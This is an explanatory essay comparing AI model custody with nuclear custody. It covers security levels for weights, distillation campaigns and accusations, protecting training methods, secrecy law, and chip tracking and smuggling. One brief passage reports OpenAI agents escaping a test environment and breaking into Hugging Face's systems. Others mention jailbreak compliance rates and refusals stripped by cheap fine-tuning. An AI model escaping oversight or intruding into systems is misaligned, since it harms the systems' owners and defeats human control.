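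The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. The researchers used these estimates and further consultation to define five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

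| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
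| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except those in production use; eight independent layers |

Much of the lower half is standard security practice. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a later guide, recommends encrypting weights, keeping them off local devices and restricting access by role. The third level is harder because it has to protect against people with authorised access. After Edward Snowden copied classified documents from the National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, much as bomber crews had once needed a civilian custodian present before inserting a capsule. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number of people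 with access to its weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

Above the third level, the threats become more numerous and more severe. The experts judged eight of the 38 routes feasible only for one or both of the two strongest of the five classes of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals may not have considered them. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. A few thought the third-level measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a determined great power.

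RAND said that the fifth level was "currently not possible". The benchmark makes an exception to its isolated network because weights in production use must be on machines that take requests from customers. Nevo said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that an attacker could not extract its weights. He compared this with secret keys, which engineers have learned through decades of trial and error to use 100 million times without revealing them. Los Alamos did not have this problem in 1945, because its custodians had to keep the plutonium safe until it was used once and had no reason to give outsiders continual access to it.

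RAND's report called for research on hardware that could use weights without releasing them. Without such hardware, the fifth level would give its strongest protection to the copies that earn a company no money directly.

### How far the laboratories have got

The RAND security levels are still in use. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard for the fifth level, came out in May 2026. It defines that level by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. The standard came out of a wider effort that includes a task force of about 40 people. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, one of the task force's leaders said that it aimed to make the fifth level available to American laboratories within three years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice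 does not reach that level, and on the present course laboratories will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research.

Outside estimates put the laboratories' security roughly in the middle of the scale. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates it as broadly equivalent to level 3, good enough to stop criminals and disloyal employees but not states. An older forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. No public audit confirms these estimates. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders have no equivalent of the Energy Department's stockpile figures to check.

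Anthropic has written more openly than most about the difficulty. Its original 2023 policy promised stricter protection against the theft of weights if its models passed certain levels of capability. In its February 2026 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company cited RAND's judgement about the highest security level and said that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind. The version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

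No break-in made public by autumn 2026 appears to have given outsiders the weights of a leading laboratory's closed model, but some have come close. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. This let them use the model, which is different from having its weights. In September 2026, according to InfoCity's news report *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), three security researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems in under three days, working under a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. They used one of Anthropic's models and spent less than $3,000 on it. OpenAI corrected the fault within 14 hours. The report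 does not mention weights, but the low cost matters because RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker could do date from 2024, and RAND warned that they might change substantially.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. State-backed intruders often remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. When liquid containing plutonium leaked at Sellafield, a discrepancy eventually appeared in the plant's nuclear material accounts. If an AI laboratory's logs missed a theft of weights, no such discrepancy would appear, and the laboratory might learn of the theft only when somebody else ran the model.

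Unlike a warhead, an AI agent can act against the systems that hold it. Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, recounts how several OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Better protection would be expensive, and it would also make work slower and less convenient. Government background checks can take months or years, and by some counts nearly half of the leading AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that top engineers would join a start-up if told to live in rural North Dakota. Nevo answered that the strictest rules would affect only the small groups who work directly with the weights, because most laboratory work does not require reading the full file. That makes the fifth level less like wartime Los Alamos, where whole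 families lived behind a fence, but the people inside would still lose speed and convenience.

A company that pays these costs also protects the public and its competitors' customers, so the country has more reason than the company to want the work done. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national programme. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research which measures mattered most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for weights came eighth. The paper calls for public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services,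 and RAND told its reviewers this and asked them to look for bias.

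## How capability spreads without the weights

A laboratory that reached the fifth security level would still sell its model's answers to the public and employ hundreds of people who know how to build another model. Other laboratories would still be working on the same problems. Outsiders could therefore end up with a model of similar ability without obtaining the weights. In 1946 Congress controlled nuclear material and also made information about nuclear weapons secret by statute, but that kind of secrecy fits AI much less well.

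### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the textbook version one developer has both. At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, and training shifts the student's weights until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. A common measure of the difference is:

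gap = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gap is 0.085. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Ordinary text shows only which token came next. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives were, so the student learns more from each example.

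Outsiders usually get less than this, because most companies return only finished text. They send many prompts, save the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. They can also ask the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step, or to grade their own model's attempts and use the grades in further training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading American laboratories set up, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much compute is available for training.

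The student lacks some of the teacher's abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" and disputes the common assumption that a student with the teacher's score on the main test has kept the ability behind the score. Earlier studies reviewed in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) found that a student can do well on new problems while its probabilities still differ substantially from the teacher's. Distillation can also change a model's social biases without affecting the usual test scores.

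A custodian's biggest worry about distillation is that the copy may not refuse what the original model refuses. A distiller pays for useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. Anthropic says that models distilled from its own are unlikely to keep its safeguards against misuse. In 2025 an American government centre tested DeepSeek's most secure model with common tricks for getting round refusals, and the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites this result. The result fits Anthropic's prediction but does not confirm it, since DeepSeek may have put less work into refusals.

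### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling the company's Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 (less than 1 percent) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

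Each account made about 670 exchanges on average, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

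The amount of text was small. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to about 128 gigabytes, an eighth the size of Mistral Large 4's weights. A limit on outgoing data can keep a weight file from leaving, but the company must still send customers the text they buy.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and in Moonshot's case it matched the data to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check its published counts and descriptions without the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it presented the campaigns as an argument for American export controls on chips, which it supports. But other American firms have made similar reports. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, cited a letter from OpenAI to a House committee and a Google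 report on threats alongside Anthropic's account. The same month, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington policy institute, the White House science office issued a memorandum describing deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China.

The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He published no technical evidence, as Sing Tao Headline's *Kimi K3｜白宮：月之暗面竊取美國AI模型 中方：停止詆毀抹黑* (2026) noted, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim groundless. A Foreign Ministry spokesman credited China's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, 2026).

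*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes an employee who defended Moonshot by pointing out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. That is too little time to train a model of that size from scratch, but it might be enough for a last round of training on Fable's answers. Other experts in the article argued that copyright does not cover a model's output, so distilling it is not theft of intellectual property.

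The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This may suggest that K3's developers deliberately trained it on Claude's outputs, but K3 could also have picked up the name from text written by Claude, which is common on the internet.

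In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies claimed that the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development.

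Part of that account cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have combined several episodes.

There is little doubt that large-scale distillation took place, because several companies reported it and Anthropic gave specific details. It is much less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, distillation's share of China's progress would be hard to quantify because other factors contributed.

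The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Companies that do this will sometimes mistake honest customers for distillers and give them worse answers. Only a company that sells no access can be sure of stopping distillation.

### Methods that people carry with them

A rival can also learn how a laboratory trains its models, a risk RAND examined separately after its study of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, such as a better way to design or train a model, improve it after its main training, or run it cheaply.

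A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training method is in the source code, the design documents, the staff's messages and slides, and the memory of everyone who has worked with it. Some of the most valuable methods are also very short. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as compact as attention, which is central to the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

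Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways a method might get out. The experts rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting careless talk, as highly feasible for all five of RAND's attacker classes, including amateurs. In the earlier study of weights, by contrast, some routes were open only to the strongest attackers.

RAND's main remedy is to divide up knowledge, so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer places store it. At the top two security levels, this could mean shielded rooms, government vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Nevo could defend strict protection for weights by saying that most staff never need to read the file. That defence is much weaker for methods, because researchers need to know a method to use or improve it.

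Stolen methods take more work to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs compute, data and good engineers. But he can use them in every model he trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of training on people's ratings of answers, which made language models far more useful. Anyone who had obtained that technique before its publication could have improved every model they built.

Better methods also reduce the advantage of having more chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that starts two years after the leader needs an eighth of the compute to reach the same performance, if it has learned the methods developed in between.

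DeepSeek, the usual example, matched leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing. RAND's researchers credit this at least partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models. But DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost covered only the final run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The three American agencies add that the $5.6 million also leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek distilled.

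### Rivals who get there anyway

Even if nobody distilled the model and nobody talked, other laboratories would still make progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap on cyberattack tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

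If a custodian received the world's best model on 1 January and never lost a copy, then by the institute's figures anyone could download a model that did about as well on those tasks some time between May and August. The custodian would still control his own file, but it would no longer give him much that others lacked. He would need a new model every few months to stay ahead. Some of his guards might still be waiting for government clearance when the model lost its lead.

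In July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked frontier models to help analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' misuse safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. They had a good reason to ask, but an attacker could have switched to GLM-5.2 too.

The lag may understate a custodian's lead. Researchers count it from a model's release, and the company may have used the model internally for months before that. Test scores can also overstate the ability of a distilled model that lacks skills the tests don't measure. More importantly, researchers have measured the lag while anyone could buy access to the leading models. If a custodian allowed no commercial use, distillers could not train on its model's outputs, and open-weight models might fall further behind. But the custodian would have to withhold every comparable model, including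 those of competing companies, since a distiller can use any of them.

### Secrecy by statute

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a class of information called Restricted Data, which Congress kept in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material. Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without secret sources. Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone about to do so.

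In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 it sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written after interviewing scientists and officials. The government conceded that his information was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some misgivings, granted a preliminary injunction that March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government's doctrine was constitutional.

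Zhang and Henderson think the law could already apply to AI. If anyone could extract nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, its weights might be secret from the moment training put the information there. With a closed model, whose owner can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. But Restricted Data covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to create a new category to make a better way to train language models secret.

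### What the First Amendment would allow

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask whether American courts would uphold such a category. They have no motive to exaggerate the legal obstacles, because they favour strong controls and one of them works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption software. A federal district court accepted in 1996 that his source code, which people write and read, was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that a machine executes. Mark and Scher put weights in the same class as object code, because engineers do not exchange ideas by discussing trillions of numbers one at a time. Engineers do write, read and argue about training algorithms, so the First Amendment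 probably protects those, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university.

The Bernstein case is not binding precedent, and the law on software remains unsettled. Mark and Scher also raise an objection to their own view. A court could separate the function of a skyscraper's lift shafts from the expression in its façade, but it might refuse to do the same for a language model, which exists to produce language. They think a licensing scheme for releasing models would probably survive even if that argument succeeded, though Congress would have to authorise it and agencies might move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

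A ban on publishing research would face a much harder test. It would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In the *Progressive* case, the government met a similar test, at least provisionally, when it sought to block publication of instructions for a hydrogen bomb. It would have a weaker case against a paper on training models more cheaply, since most of the paper's uses are harmless and any damage would depend on what somebody later built.

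The law is therefore most permissive about weights, which a custodian can at least lock up, and strictest about methods, which people leak in conversation. A company can keep its own methods secret through employment contracts and trade-secret law, as the leading laboratories do, but this doesn't stop a university group from finding the same method and publishing it.

### What a few months are worth

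In 1940, physicists began voluntarily withholding papers, including a report that carbon absorbs few neutrons and that graphite would therefore work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough for their key experiments. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist, an authority on classification at Oak Ridge, who thought the German programme might have gone very differently with the American result. Secrecy delayed the programme by years because the Germans had made a mistake that the paper would have corrected. Many AI laboratories now work on the same questions, so one laboratory's mistake does not hold up the others.

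Later atomic history is less favourable to secrecy. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union did not test one until 1949, largely because it had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. Phillips had a design but no material. Much of the delay that seemed to come from secrecy was the time it took to obtain fissile material. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also needs hardware, but can rent it.

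Even a lead of a few months can be valuable if somebody uses it. A custodian whose model finds flaws in common software can give the model first to the people who maintain that software, and the flaws they repair stay repaired after open-weight models catch up. When the danger is advice on making a weapon, a delay helps only if a defence will be ready before the delay ends. CNAS's analysts think each lead matters more now, because AI systems may soon speed up AI research and a rival who distils the newest model would share the gain.

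A few months is very little time to set up an institution. Congress argued for most of a year before it passed the Atomic Energy Act, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over the stockpile five months after Truman signed it, when no other country had a bomb yet. On the same timetable, a civilian agency for AI would receive a model that open-weight developers had already matched or would soon match.

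## Chips and data centres as the countable part of AI

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and engineers carry training methods in their heads, but both are useless without chips to do the calculations. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, can only be in one place at a time and leaves a sales record. The comparison with atomic weapons is therefore strongest when applied to the hardware.

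### Why chips resemble fissile material

The Atomic Energy Commission could limit the number of bombs because fissile material was scarce, came from a few plants and could be in only one place. Advanced AI chips are scarce too. Nvidia designs most of those on the open market, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces them. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The finished chips are also concentrated, with 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A chip's working time is limited as well, because an hour used by one company is unavailable to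 everyone else.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium. It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb, and cites a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. The correlation probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because the models trained with the most compute are mostly recent ones that also benefit from better methods.

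Under their scheme, a seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the declared inventory, tamper-evident cameras would watch them between visits, and officials would verify that chips declared obsolete by their owner were destroyed. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a narrower aim than the Commission had. They want to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they expect the great powers to have powerful AI regardless.

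Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also concludes that controls should focus on hardware, but he wants weights to stay available. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that most countries cannot train a frontier model and depend on open weights for any AI capacity of their own. He argues that if rich countries restrict weights, people will get them through unsupervised channels. He compares weights with encryption software, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s, and notes that export controls on physical goods have worked reasonably well.

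Gomes would therefore put the rules into the chips. A chip would sign a record of its part in any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware, and chips would have to check in with an authority at intervals or lose some of their functions. Under the rule about registered copies, a model would be in one known place, as a plutonium capsule naturally was. But the rule would work only on chips that enforced it. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could run it on an older chip as many times as they liked. Gomes accepts that the nuclear comparison is "functional and institutional, not literal".

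### What governments can count

Chip sales are the easiest to count. Outside researchers already estimate them from company accounts and customs records, and a government can demand more detail. But American export law has a large gap. A company needs a licence to ship advanced AI servers to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, and what happens to the servers after delivery depends on the buyer's honesty.

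Checking a chip's location would help close that gap. The chip holds a secret key and answers a signal from a computer whose position is known. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

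Congress has come close to requiring something like this with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would oblige companies to know where their exported chips are through inspections, sworn statements or location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could of course do it. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in.

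In early December 2026 the sponsors secured the consent of the last senator they needed to add the act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It was not yet law. If it passes, officials will be able to find a diverted chip but not switch it off (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they could connect.

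Chips that could be disabled remotely would be controlled as well as counted, which would raise the question of who can shut them down. Gomes discusses a proposal for chips that obey a shutdown order only when several parties have signed it. Its proponents compare this to the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. Gomes also reports a concern that even friendly countries would avoid chips that a foreign government could disable.

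Any such feature would apply mainly to new chips. This limit matters less because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would provide about 16 percent of the world's total computing power after two years (1 ÷ 2.5²). But those older chips would still work, and Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to adopt an American requirement.

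Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Outsiders can already estimate the size of some foreign sites. For example, Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite images would easily reveal undeclared data centres, but they give no evidence for this. The claim is more plausible for a site the size of a power station than for a few rows of servers in a warehouse.

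Governments can also require reports of large training runs, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in a law on frontier models later that year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. These rules rely on developers to calculate their own totals, and no authority measures the chips' use directly.

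### Chips that go missing

Smuggling tests how well chips can be counted in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate's 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

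Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, nearly 300,000 chips' worth, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses. The share of smuggling that is detected could be from 10 to 80 percent, and the central value of 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

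The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, closely resembles nuclear material accounting. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, more than a third, unaccounted for. Missing servers can't be explained by residue stuck to equipment, as missing plutonium powder sometimes can, but they could still be in a warehouse or have gone to another customer. Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law.

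National trade figures can also show a gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Inspections have been easier to fool. In the largest American case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect machines already sent to China. A location check would have exposed the dummies, because they have no key to answer with.

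Other schemes needed only false paperwork. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports the indictment of Greg Lui, whose company allegedly declared customers in Malaysia and Singapore and had freight firms forward the servers to China. Some routes started inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned American companies had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found signs in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had acquired restricted chips directly.

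These cases support both sides of the argument. Chip controls leak badly. Together, the 660,000 smuggled chips could have trained about 23 models at once at the old American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, since each run takes roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days. But even Epoch AI's upper figure for smuggling is only about 7 percent of the world's computing power. It is possible to put a rough ceiling on the loss of chips, as it is for plutonium but not for model weights.

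### What a count leaves out

A custodian who counted nuclear capsules knew what they were for, but the same chip can forecast the weather or search for software flaws. Although uranium has civilian uses too, inspectors can measure its enrichment, and reactor fuel at 5 percent uranium-235 will not make a bomb. No measurement of a chip can distinguish a harmless stock from a dangerous one. The closest substitute is the number of chips wired together, but a company serving millions of customers needs as many as one training a model.

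People can also use a chip without moving it. A company in Beijing can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would correctly show that they were in Malaysia. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American export controls generally permit them, subject to restrictions on the customer and the purpose. Congress may narrow that permission. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, another of the chip measures in the defence bill. To enforce those provisions, officials would need to know who the customers of data centres around the world are, which is a different job from counting chips.

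Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen processors. A processor that answers late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects commercial secrets but means that the check alone can't distinguish training from serving customers. The signed records that Gomes proposes would show more, but he concedes that verifying the total compute of a training run at scale is still a research problem. Developers might also learn to divide one run among several smaller sites, and Belfield says that advances in distributed training would weaken his whole case.

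### A threshold that erodes

A reporting threshold becomes less reliable as better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train and shows how much compute an equally capable model would need if methods kept improving at that rate, or twice as fast.

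| Years from now | Operations needed at 3 times a year | H100 chips for 100 days | Operations needed at 6 times a year | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

The chip numbers assume that each H100 achieves 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its theoretical speed. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the first run draws about 40 megawatts. After two years at the faster rate, a run with the same result would draw about 1 megawatt, which is normal for a large office building. The Lui indictment includes an order for 27 servers for about $7.6 million in total, or $280,000 each. At that price, if each server held the usual eight chips, the hardware would cost about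 $1 billion for the first run and about $28 million for the later one.

At the slower rate, the run would drop below the European threshold after 25 months, and at the faster rate after 15. Past rates may not continue. An agency could lower its threshold every year, but each cut would cover more companies and universities with harmless projects, and the number with enough chips is rising quickly. A fixed threshold would still cover the newest frontier models, because developers will use the efficiency gains to train larger ones, but it would miss later models that matched those officials had once thought dangerous enough to regulate.

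Some of the most worrying changes to a model need almost no compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's refusals by training it further on as few as ten examples, for under 20 cents.

A bomb's need for fissile material falls much more slowly. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface, so a small lump of plutonium cannot explode unless the designer compresses it. Ordinary explosives can compress metal only to a limited degree. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the lowest estimate of what a highly skilled builder would need is 3 kilograms. International inspectors could therefore use the same 8-kilogram figure for decades.

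### Running a finished model

The numbers so far are for training, and someone who already has the weights needs far less hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the largest models that anyone can download. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes Moonshot's advice to run it on "64 or more accelerators" and gives the file size as 1.56 terabytes.

Hyperstack, another company that rents out chips, explains that the advice is about efficiency. The minimum number of chips depends mainly on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 20 of them can just hold the file, but the machine also needs room for working data. The Kimi K3 setup guide for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, lists configurations of 32 H100s or as few as 8 of a newer Nvidia chip. At the prices in the indictment, 32 H100s in four servers would cost about $1.1 million. Renting them for a day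 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $2,300.

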